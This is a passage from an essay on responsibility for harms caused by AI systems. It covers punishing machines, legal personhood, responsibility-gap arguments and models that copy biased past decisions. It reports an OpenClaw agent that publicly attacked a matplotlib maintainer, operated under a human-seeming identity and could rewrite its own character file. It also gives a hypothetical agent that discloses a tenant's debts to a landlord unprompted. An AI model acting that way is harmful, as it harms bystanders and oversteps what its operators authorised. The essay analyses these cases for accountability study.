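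On scales where a negative number meant disagreement, the same people disagreed on average that punishing a machine would provide retribution (−0.89) or deter it from further offences (−0.75), but agreed that it could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), and a court could not collect damages from a machine that owned nothing. A smaller survey with a representative sample gave similar results.

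In a study by Lima and colleagues, participants who thought the machine was more likely to be reformed were no keener to punish it than others (the correlation was −0.02), while those with more faith in deterrence or retribution were somewhat keener (0.34 and 0.28). This counts against their suggestion that people may really want to reform the machine. It seems more likely that many people simply react to harm by wanting to punish whatever caused it, as people have in the past. Cogley mentions medieval courts that executed pigs for murder and sentenced a rooster to death for laying an egg.

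Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, think lawmakers should take the wish to punish machines seriously, because victims may stay dissatisfied if the law punishes a human stand-in or does something to the machine that doesn't feel like punishment. Deleting a program may not feel like punishment, since people don't generally regard being switched off as harmful. Nobody knows how large this "satisfaction gap" is, and it may be smaller for administrative decisions than for the offences in medicine and war that Lima and colleagues asked about. A tenant who loses a rent payment may mostly want the money, an apology and some assurance that it won't happen again, all of which the office can provide.

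### Giving software assets to lose

A legal person is anything the law treats as having its own rights and duties, so it can own property, make contracts and appear as a defendant. Companies are legal persons. If an AI system were one too, a court could order it to pay its victims from its own funds.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. AI and robotics experts denounced the idea in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. In 2019 the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered criminal punishment instead. According to Ungless and colleagues, Abbott and Sarch thought that punishing an AI system could express condemnation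 and deter others from developing similar products, but that the drawbacks would be too great. They preferred to designate a "responsible person" who would face liability for the system's crimes.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with corporations. Both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives, and we already hold corporations responsible for what they do. List tentatively concludes that AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible agents with limited legal personhood. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to function as moral agents or someone had arranged to take on the liability.

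The comparison between AI systems and companies works better for compensation than for punishment. A fine on a company takes money from its shareholders and can lead to its managers losing their jobs, so it threatens people who can change what the company does. Losing money would change an AI system's conduct only if the system planned around keeping it. Even with companies, fines don't always satisfy the public. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted to see individual bankers punished as well as their banks.

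*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent defence of sanctioning machines. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as needed, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. Its main precedent is maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim. The rule exists because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies while the ship is in the harbour, not because anyone thinks the ship is guilty. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its funds or shut it down.

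They also cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, so giving them property would make it possible to deter them. This partly answers the objection about deterrence, provided that the system plans ahead and values what it owns. A sanctioned agent might also clone itself and carry on under a new identity, much as the owners of a failing company can start another one to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues therefore want agents to register under identities they can't transfer and to put up money they would forfeit for violations.

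The most common objection is that personhood would protect the people behind the system. Suppose the housing office's vendor sets up its agent as a legal person with £50,000, and the agent wrongly refuses 200 tenants who lose £1,000 each. If the tenants can claim only against the agent, they get £250 each. A legislature could demand larger reserves or compulsory insurance, but it could impose the same requirement on the vendor or the office without making the agent a person.

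Companies already have a motive to try something like this. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, but it would have been stronger if the chatbot had been a legal person. The public may not always resist such a move. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment in which presenting an AI failure as a moral violation led participants to judge the AI more harshly, but not the organisation, programmers or users behind it. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility.

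The case for personhood is strongest for agents that have no identifiable owner, but software that decides about benefits, loans or jobs usually has one, such as a housing office. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person, which would give victims someone to pursue without making the software a defendant. Leibo and colleagues doubt that naming an owner is enough, because the owner can still argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did. This is a problem where liability depends on foresight, but a legislature can change that rule without making the software a legal person.

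## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

If punishing software makes little sense, either people are to blame for what it does or nobody is. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be no one who can fairly be blamed. Most later writing on the subject attacks or defends a step in his argument.

### The lift that learned

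Responsibility for what an ordinary machine does depends on who controls it. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and operators who use it as specified accept responsibility for the results. Matthias says that if a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. If a technician steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, when each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician isn't at fault and society bears the loss.

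Matthias thinks that learning machines will make such cases common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict what it will do in a particular case, and so lack that control.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
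4. Giving up such machines is unrealistic, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. So there will be harms for which nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts in an office tower, controlled by software that learns by trial and error how to keep waiting times short. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to leave idle lifts there, and afterwards to stop. One day it leaves an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the software had changed its own settings since the sale. It may be possible to prove that the software will eventually reach the best possible average waiting time, but it can only get there by trying things that sometimes fail. In Matthias's view, such errors are part of how the machine works, so a programmer can't simply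 remove them as bugs.

Matthias takes the third step for granted, and Sparrow's argument about punishment is one way to defend it. The fourth step explains why Matthias doesn't just recommend a ban. He thinks that traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complicated to be handled by programs that a person could check line by line. In a note, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell.

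### Running the argument on the housing office

The argument hardly applies to the housing office's written rules, because people wrote every line. Matthias agrees that programmers are responsible for such software.

The trained model is a harder case, because nobody chose its weights. Matthias counts the opacity of neural networks as a loss of control. But the office's model doesn't change after its training, so the results of tests run in January still hold in March. The office can test the model on thousands of old and invented applications before using it to refuse anyone. A director who skips those tests can't use ignorance of what they would have shown as an excuse. There may still be some rare combination of facts that no reasonable tester would have tried, and Matthias's second step is plausible for the few tenants whose applications contain it.

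Now suppose that the office lets the model adjust its weights every night to match the decisions that caseworkers made that day. By March, the model is different from the one that was tested in January and that someone approved then. This case is much closer to the lift. Even so, the office could freeze the model or test each update before using it, though the model would then learn more slowly.

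The argument fits the AI agent best, even if its weights never change. The agent chooses its own steps and deals with documents and people that nobody at the office has seen. Matthias observes that a program of this kind acts out of its maker's sight, so people may discover a fault long after they could have stopped it. Suppose the agent writes to a landlord to confirm the rent and, though no one told it to, mentions that the tenant is behind on other payments. The landlord then decides not to renew the lease.

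The fourth step looks weak for all these systems. Learning software may be the only way to run sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but the office used to apply its rules without it. If the office moves to a system it can't predict, it does so to save money or time, or to make better decisions. Those can be good reasons, but the office still has to defend them.

### Whether the choice to use the machine is control enough

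The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, contrary to the claim that people in charge lack control. He also argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The comparable person at the housing office is the director, who decides whether the agent handles applications at all.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make a similar point about child soldiers, whom Sparrow had compared to autonomous weapons. They think Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent to do it, just as it is to let a learner driver take the car out alone.

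*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but most people would still hold them responsible because they knew about the risk and chose to drive.

These examples show that responsibility doesn't require control at the moment of harm, but they help less when it was reasonable to use the machine, because in each example someone did something wrong at the start. If doctors had cleared the driver after ten years without a seizure, most of us would call the injury an accident.

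Simpson and Müller deny that nearly autonomous robots create a gap in responsibility, though they concede that acceptable malfunctions leave some deaths for which no one is blameworthy. They compare robots with bridges, which engineers build to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires. If a bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, and making it withstand such a flood would have taken money better spent elsewhere, nobody is to blame. Similarly, a drug company that knows one patient in a thousand will hallucinate may owe those patients compensation, but selling the drug can still be right.

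They attach two conditions. The people exposed to the machine must face less risk than they would without it, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. An example they take from the philosopher James Lenman shows why reducing the total harm isn't enough. In it, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are likely to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, so 20 are likely to die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for most people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, so only 11 are likely to die. Most people would object to the second policy, because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. By the same reasoning, the housing office couldn't excuse a model that halved wrongful refusals overall but doubled them for disabled tenants.

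Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set a comparable standard for AI. This reply is strong for agents but weaker for the frozen model, since the office can measure how often the model and the caseworkers each disagree with a careful second review, separately for each group of tenants.

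### How much a person has to foresee

Everyone knows that cars hit cyclists, even though nobody can predict which cyclist a self-driving car will hit. The handbook chapter argues that this general knowledge is enough to make a user who takes the risk anyway a fair candidate for blame, and that a user who never thought about the risk should have done so. Matthias had anticipated a similar argument. He wrote that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance doesn't help us determine who is responsible when one doesn't.

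His answer seems too quick, because knowing the statistics is often what makes a person responsible. A doctor who prescribes a drug without mentioning a common side effect isn't excused by not knowing which patient would suffer it. But he could give a better reply, which is that any harm is foreseeable if we describe it broadly enough. Before the office bought the agent, it could foresee that the agent might treat a tenant wrongly, just as it could foresee that a caseworker might. If that were enough to make someone responsible, ignorance would never excuse anyone.

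A workable test might be whether the foreseeable risk was specific enough to suggest a precaution. The office knew that its agent could read tenants' files and email landlords, so it could have foreseen that private information might leak, even without imagining the particular letter. It could then have blocked unreviewed messages to outsiders. The test doesn't cover harms that no precaution would have addressed, and the handbook chapter likewise accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility when the consequences were unforeseeable.

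### Agreeing to answer beforehand

Perhaps somebody can accept responsibility in advance, so that nobody has to work out afterwards who holds it. By Matthias's own account, operators already do this with ordinary machines. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), the philosopher Daniel Tigard has proposed a forward-looking, corrective kind of responsibility. Before the agent handles its first application, the housing office's director could sign a statement promising to explain the agent's decisions and put its mistakes right.

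A promise like this creates duties, and a director who breaks it deserves blame for breaking it. But the promise doesn't make the director guilty of the agent's mistakes, just as promising to pay for a broken window doesn't make a parent the person who broke it. The promise can therefore lead to an explanation and a remedy, but it can't satisfy anyone who wants someone to blame for the mistakes themselves.

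Having a director sign for an agent's decisions can also be unfair. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for an arrangement in which the person responsible on paper has no authority to intervene. If the vendor's contract forbids the director from switching the agent off, signing only ensures that the director will be blamed for decisions they couldn't stop. The director should refuse to sign until the contract changes.

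### Nobody responsible, or nobody found

Some apparent gaps in responsibility are only gaps in our knowledge. Someone who steps in chewing gum may never find out who dropped it, but whoever did was in the wrong. The handbook chapter makes the same point about the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design was poor. There was plenty of blame to assign, though it was hard to say how much belonged to each person.

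In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, so no blame is missing, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the others. They think the real danger is a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than it morally ought to be.

This is an attractive way of sorting cases, and it directs attention to the machine's safety instead of to finding a culprit. It works less well when many people each make a small, excusable contribution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car that depends on a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, a standards body and a licensing agency. Such a car might have an avoidable crash that none of them could have predicted or prevented alone. Many victims will feel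 that saying no blame is missing, because no individual deserves any, only restates their complaint.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has been too narrow, because it is almost entirely about blame. They call the gap in blame the culpability gap and add three other responsibility gaps, which can occur even when the software doesn't learn.

Their "moral accountability gap" concerns people's ordinary ability to explain their actions. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. A caseworker who follows the model's score may likewise be unable to explain a refusal to the tenant, even if the refusal was correct and nobody is to blame.

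The public accountability gap arises when officials can't explain themselves to a forum, in Bovens's sense of the word. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute it to a shift of discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of American welfare systems whose contractors were unable or unwilling to say why their software had failed. The gap widens when data pass through many agencies, because a citizen may not know which agency introduced an error.

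The fourth gap, the "active responsibility gap", arises before any harm occurs. People who design or use AI may not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. An example is a manager who sincerely believes that the company benefits the public and that side effects are somebody else's concern.

The distinction is useful because a measure that closes one gap can leave the others open. Compensation without proof of fault would pay the housing office's tenants without telling them anything. A readable model would help the caseworker explain a refusal but wouldn't make the vendor answer to parliament. The last three gaps don't depend on Matthias's claim about prediction, so objections to that claim don't affect them. All three can arise with the office's written rules if a contractor wrote the code and keeps it secret. They also seem easier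 to close, because training, contracts and disclosure rules can help considerably.

### Whether a gap would be so bad

The philosopher Peter Königs grants that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but doubts that the gaps are a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a reply to Königs, objects that this position undermines itself. Calling something a gap means that something that ought to be there is missing, so nobody can consistently believe in the gap and be indifferent to it. That may be right about the word "gap", but Königs's doubt remains if we restate it as a question about what exactly we lose when there is nobody to blame.

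The handbook chapter considers two things that might be lost if no one is responsible. One is prevention, since blame discourages people from repeating a wrong. But if a recruitment program rejects every woman's application, a programmer may be able to fix it even if there is no one to punish. The other is respect for the victim, which punishment expresses by marking the wrong as a wrong. People can also express respect without a culprit, as they do for the dead at a funeral.

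Both answers are only partly convincing. The programmer repairs the software because somebody wants it repaired, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame will be less careful about safety. The funeral comparison works for a soldier killed by a malfunction, but a tenant who lost a home has no equivalent ceremony. A sincere apology might come close, but it has to come from someone who accepts some responsibility.

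Danaher's earlier work on the retribution gap concerned harms that leave people with no one to punish. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they can help with tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody and further thought can't remove the conflict. People cope with such choices by pretending they were easy, passing them to someone else, or making them and living with the guilt. All three responses have drawbacks, and passing the choice on usually just moves the guilt to another person. A machine would feel no guilt, so delegating to it could do less harm, provided that we accept the resulting gap.

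Suppose the housing office has money for one more family and two have equally strong claims. Whoever chooses may be troubled by the decision, and it is hard to see what anyone gains from that. Letting a machine choose would spare the caseworker, but so would a lottery, which suggests that the benefit comes from giving up the choice and has little to do with the machine's intelligence. The case for welcoming a responsibility gap is also limited to true dilemmas. Most disputed refusals aren't dilemmas, because the tenant either met the conditions or didn't. An office that is short of money also has a motive to present its budget limits as a tragic dilemma.

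### A definition precise enough to calculate with

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, try to determine mathematically when a responsibility gap exists. In their model, people or machines act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome if, on its turn, it could have guaranteed a better outcome whatever the later agents did. There is a gap if a bad outcome can happen with no responsible agent.

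Their example is clemency for an innocent prisoner on death row. In many US states, both a board and the governor must support clemency, and the board decides first.

- If the board supports clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible, since granting it would certainly have saved the prisoner.
- If the board refuses, the governor can do nothing and so isn't responsible. The board isn't responsible either, because the governor might have refused anyway, so supporting clemency wouldn't have guaranteed anything.

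In the second case an innocent person dies and, by this definition, no one is responsible. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the governor would then be in the board's position.

Changing the order in which people choose sometimes prevents a responsibility gap. Ann, Bob and Charles each have a red, a white and a blue costume, and a dance competition will disqualify them unless Ann matches at least one of the men. If they all choose at once, none of them can guarantee a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses last, she can always match somebody, and she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. If she chooses first, both men are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion and regard it as another fault, because each man can blame the other.

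The housing office has the clemency problem if a tenant must pass the model's assessment and then get a signature from a caseworker who can't overrule a fail. Letting the caseworker overrule both passes and fails would remove the problem.

Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking for gaps is hard in general. A procedure has no gaps if, for every bad sequence of actions, some agent had an action that would have prevented the bad outcome whatever actions followed. When the procedure is described compactly, checking this three-layered condition is complete for Π₃, a class of problems for which computer scientists know no efficient method. Checking for diffusion needs only two layers, and so does checking that a procedure is free of both faults. The second result is surprising because one would expect the combined check to be at least as hard as the harder of its parts. An office with three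 decision-makers can still check its procedure by writing out every possibility in a table.

The definition is more open to question than the proofs, because it considers whether an agent could have prevented an outcome and ignores fault. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a driver brakes lawfully at a yellow light and a lorry hits him from behind. The definition makes the driver responsible, since driving on would have avoided the collision, but not the lorry driver, because a loaded lorry couldn't have stopped in time. Few courts would agree. Most people would also blame a clemency board that refused without reading the file. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival definition that makes an agent responsible if its action made the bad outcome certain, and the board would be responsible under that definition. The clemency gap may therefore come from the definition rather than the procedure.

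### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that beyond a certain level of autonomy no fair allocation of responsibility is possible. They require four things of an allocation:

- Only those who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
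- The shares add up to 1.

The problem arises when humans and AI systems form a loop, each reacting to what the other does. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI system an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is how often the system acts outside what its supervisor would approve multiplied by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its joint results with a probability above 1 − *a*, where *a* is the lowest score in the loop. In a loop with *n* members, the members' shares of responsibility can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1, and some responsibility belongs to nobody.

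Suppose the housing office's agent drafts decisions, a caseworker edits them, the agent adapts to the edits, and the caseworker comes to rely on the drafts. The loop has two members, so the threshold is 1/2. If the agent's score is 0.6, each can bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, so at least 0.2 is left over. If the caseworker only reviewed finished drafts and the agent never adapted, there would be no loop and the theorem wouldn't apply.

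The arithmetic is sound, but the proof fails if we drop either the second or the fourth requirement, and both are doubtful. Responsibility isn't obviously a fixed quantity to divide up. In a case that Jiang and Naumov discuss, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only because both did. Each is responsible for the deaths, and neither is less responsible because the other also polluted. A person's responsibility also doesn't shrink because the harm was unlikely. Someone who fires a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at another person, and kills them, is fully responsible for the death, not one-sixth responsible.

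The theorem is too permissive in one respect, because it allows the software agent to bear a share. If the agent's score were 0.4, each member could bear up to 0.6 and the shares could add up to 1, but only if the agent bore at least 0.4. Anyone who accepts the third step of Matthias's argument would say that nobody bears the agent's share.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge several limits, including that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as in some traditions that treat responsibility as collective. They tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which confirmed that the model is consistent but couldn't show that it describes real systems. Their result is best read as an argument against dividing blame for a joint process into individual percentages. Courts already avoid such division in some cases by holding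 each of several defendants liable for the whole harm.

### The agent whose operator nobody could find

Nguyen and colleagues make the most thorough recent case that responsibility can be truly absent. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries, unless the arrangement changes. To identify these arrangements, they analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had recorded for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical jobs, and the rest worked on legal or social questions. From this they drew up a list of 20 conditions, each with a diagnostic question, such as whether a specific person is accountable for bad outcomes.

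People who build or run AI systems often don't know that accountability standards exist, a condition that appeared in the interviews but in none of the papers. This problem is much more ordinary than the ones philosophers discuss, and training could help address it.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the list to OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the Python programming language. After the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of the maintainers, too quickly for any human overseer to step in. The agent had a blog and accounts under a name that passed for human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments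 he saw sided with the agent. The agent posted an apology and immediately went back to submitting code to other projects.

Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions. Hundreds of people had contributed to OpenClaw, and no one in particular was in charge of it. Its licence disclaimed liability, it had no central off switch, and the agent could rewrite the file that described its own character.

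The number 17 is less informative than it looks, because the answer to several of the questions is "no" for practically any software, including a spreadsheet. These include whether the system is a legal person and whether it can learn from consequences as a responsible being would. Nguyen and colleagues also worked from three public sources, and they point out that OpenClaw may be an extreme case because it is so autonomous.

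Somebody had installed the agent, connected it to the internet and left it running with the means to publish, so the incident doesn't show that nobody was responsible. That person may not have foreseen an attack on a stranger, but could have required approval before anything was posted. For that week, the gap was mainly that others didn't know who the person was, as with the chewing gum on the pavement. This still mattered in practice, because a forum can't question an operator it can't find. Registration of the kind Blycha and colleagues propose would have dealt with this part of the problem, but not with the contributors' disclaimers.

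Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a scale, so their conclusion is milder than the title *No One to Blame* suggests. Some conditions could be fixed by dividing duties clearly inside one organisation. Others would need new laws, which the companies that profit from the current laws will resist. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end of the scale, where the aim is to hold the software itself to account. For such cases they suggest making people liable regardless of fault, or keeping the system out of use. The housing office could do either, because its tenants, unlike the matplotlib maintainer, know who is running the agent.

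## Models trained to repeat past decisions

Whoever is accountable for the housing office's model has to defend choices that other people made years earlier. The model's 20,000 training labels were caseworkers' decisions, so it learned to predict what caseworkers would decide. Its training included no separate information about whether a tenant was entitled to the money.

Suppose that 100 of the old files record identical facts, and that caseworkers paid 60 of those tenants and refused 40. Training looks for the score *s* that fits these labels best. A common measure of the misfit is the squared error, 60(1 − *s*)² + 40*s*², which is smallest when *s* is 0.6. More generally, the score estimates

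P(the office would have paid | the recorded facts).

A model trained on past decisions estimates the probability that a caseworker would have paid a tenant, given the recorded facts. The office would presumably prefer to know the probability that the tenant was entitled to payment, given those facts. The two probabilities are equal only if, among tenants with those facts, caseworkers wrongly paid as many as they wrongly refused. Training the model to predict a later outcome instead avoids this problem but creates others.

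### What the model keeps and what it loses

The model reproduces any consistent pattern in caseworkers' decisions, as long as the recorded facts show which cases it applied to. If caseworkers always refused tenants above the income limit, those tenants get scores close to 0. If they were harder on tenants born abroad, and the files record birthplace, those tenants get lower scores too. Training doesn't distinguish the policy from the prejudice, because both are patterns in the past decisions.

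A model trained on past decisions mostly averages out the moods of the caseworkers who made them. If a caseworker refused more people on Friday afternoons, the model scores everyone slightly lower, but an applicant's score no longer depends on whether their file comes up on a Friday.

The model can't learn from anything that caseworkers knew but didn't write down. A caseworker may have paid a tenant because she saw an eviction notice during the interview. If the file contains only the income and the rent, the model associates the payment with those, and the next tenant with an eviction notice gets an average score. The labels also omit the reasons for decisions. A refusal for a missing payslip has the same label as a refusal for excessive income, although the tenant with the missing payslip could have found it and got the money a week later.

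Changes in the law cause errors for a similar reason. Suppose the income limit went up a year ago, and 1,000 of the files are from tenants whose income falls between the old limit and the new one. Caseworkers refused the 900 who applied before the change and paid the 100 who applied after it. Unless the model takes the application date into account, it gives such tenants a score of 0.1 and refuses them support, although the law now entitles them to it.

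### How a 20-point gap becomes a rule

Suppose 1,000 tenants from a northern district and 1,000 from a southern one applied in the past. All were eligible, and their files were otherwise alike. Caseworkers paid 70 per cent of the northern tenants and 50 per cent of the southern ones, so the model learns to score northern tenants 0.7 and southern tenants 0.5. The office sets the threshold at 0.6, perhaps because it paid 60 per cent of these tenants overall.

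Under the model, all northern tenants now receive payments and no southern tenants do. The gap in payment rates has grown from 20 percentage points to 100, and eligible southern tenants, who used to have an even chance of being paid, now have no chance.

A routine accuracy test wouldn't catch this, because it measures agreement with past decisions. The model agrees with the caseworkers about the 700 northern tenants they paid and the 500 southern tenants they refused, which is 60 per cent of the 2,000. With a threshold of 0.4, it would pay everybody and agree with the caseworkers about the 700 northern and 500 southern tenants they paid, which is also 60 per cent. A model that pays every eligible tenant would therefore get the same score as one that refuses everyone in the southern district.

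Real models use many facts, so scores would vary within each district. Suppose half the northern tenants score 0.8 and half 0.6, while half the southern tenants score 0.6 and half 0.4. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.5. If the office pays everyone who scores at least 0.6, it pays all the northern tenants and half the southern ones, a gap of 50 points. Thresholds don't always widen the gap, and a threshold of 0.4 would remove it because the office would pay everyone. The office could also keep the gap at about 20 points by paying each tenant with a probability equal to their score, but it would be hard to defend a lottery designed to reproduce the old caseworkers' unfairness.

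Deleting the district from the data may not fix the problem if the landlord's name or the tenant's doctor still reveals the district.

### A strict caseworker and a lenient one

Averaging can also help tenants. Suppose two caseworkers receive files at random. Among tenants whose files record the same facts, one caseworker pays 40 per cent of them and the other pays 80 per cent. If the office leaves the caseworker's name out of the features, the model gives all these tenants a score of 0.6, and with a threshold of 0.5 the office pays them all. Any two of them now always receive the same decision, which would have happened only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) with the caseworkers deciding.

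This is an improvement, given how much an asylum applicant's chances in Miami depended on the judge. But the averaged standard may be wrong. If the office set the threshold at 0.65, the model would refuse all these tenants and so be harsher than the strict caseworker. The same could happen with a model trained on equal numbers of Colombian claims from the two Miami judges who granted 5 and 88 per cent of such claims. If nothing else in the files distinguished the claims, every applicant would score 0.465. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would treat the applicants alike but refuse them all.

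### When the copy beats the judge

Psychologists worked out decades ago that a model of a person's decisions might do better than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings of 861 psychiatric patients by 29 clinical psychologists. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and the psychologists had to judge which it was from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the actual diagnoses to choose the weights.

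He then compared the psychologists and their models with the diagnoses. The average correlation was .28 for the psychologists and .31 for the models, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship. Both figures are low, but 86 per cent of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent still were.

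His equations show where the improvement came from. A model's correlation with the diagnosis is the product of two numbers: how closely its predictions match those of the best possible weighted sum (.68 on average) and how well that sum predicts the diagnosis (.46). The product is .31. The psychologists applied their own weights inconsistently, which multiplied this figure by .77 and lowered it to about .24, but they regained about .05 through insights that a weighted sum can't capture. So the model gained about .07 by being consistent and lost about .05 by discarding those insights.

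*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives reason to doubt that the judges' weights were worth copying. It describes a study, first published in 1971, of how well the University of Oregon's psychology department chose its graduate students. Teachers later rated 111 of the admitted students. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated .19 with the teachers' ratings, though Dawes could use only 23 students for that comparison because the committee's rating scale had changed. The ratings from a model of the committee correlated .25. Putting test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of .48.

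Dawes and a colleague also tried thousands of models with random weights, requiring only that factors such as better grades always count in an applicant's favour. These models averaged .39, well above the model of the committee. Across five data sets, including Goldberg's, the models of the judges always beat the judges. However, random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from applying a sensible formula consistently. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it.

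There is one published exception to the finding that models of people's decisions predict better than the people themselves. Forty-three loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, they classified 44.4 firms correctly, compared with 43.3 for models trained to reproduce their judgments. When Goldberg rescaled the data, however, 72 per cent of the models beat their loan officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 firms correctly.

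These results are encouraging for the housing office, but less so than they look. The psychologists' ratings could be checked against a diagnosis, whereas the office may have no independent record of who should have been paid. If its managers can agree on which facts matter, adding them up with equal weights might work better than imitating the caseworkers. A correlation across all tenants can also hide how a model treats some of them, since the model could rank tenants better than the caseworkers did and still mark down everyone from the south. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that a model of judges will contain any misconception the judges share.

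### St George's and Amazon

In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing applicants for interview. He also hoped it would remove inconsistencies between the people doing the choosing. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that he studied how staff chose applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

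The program gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have missed out on an interview purely because of their sex or race. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found that the school had discriminated.

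Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected what the panel was already doing. Franglen adjusted it by hand instead of training it automatically, but like the housing office, he wanted it to match past decisions closely. Its high correlation with those decisions made it look successful, but also meant that it had copied the discrimination in them.

Schools without such programs were not necessarily fairer. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Nobody could say how much of that difference was due to discrimination, because the schools did not know how many people from ethnic minorities had applied. St George's at least had a written program that someone could inspect, although many of its staff never looked and those who knew what it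 contained didn't report it.

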